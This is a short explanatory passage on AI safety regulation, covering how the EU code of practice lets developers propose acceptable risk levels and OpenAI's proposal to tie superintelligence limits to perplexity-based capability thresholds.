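Under the code, developers can express their risk estimates as numbers, as words such as "moderate", or as a position on a risk matrix. They propose the acceptable level of risk themselves, but the EU's AI Office can challenge their reasoning. In nuclear power, the US regulator chose the safety goals itself.

In late 2026 Anthropic's Amodei called for laws on risk assessment, independent testing and the pace of development. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

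OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want society to decide how far AI may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal also doesn't settle what role governments would have or how anyone would enforce the limits.
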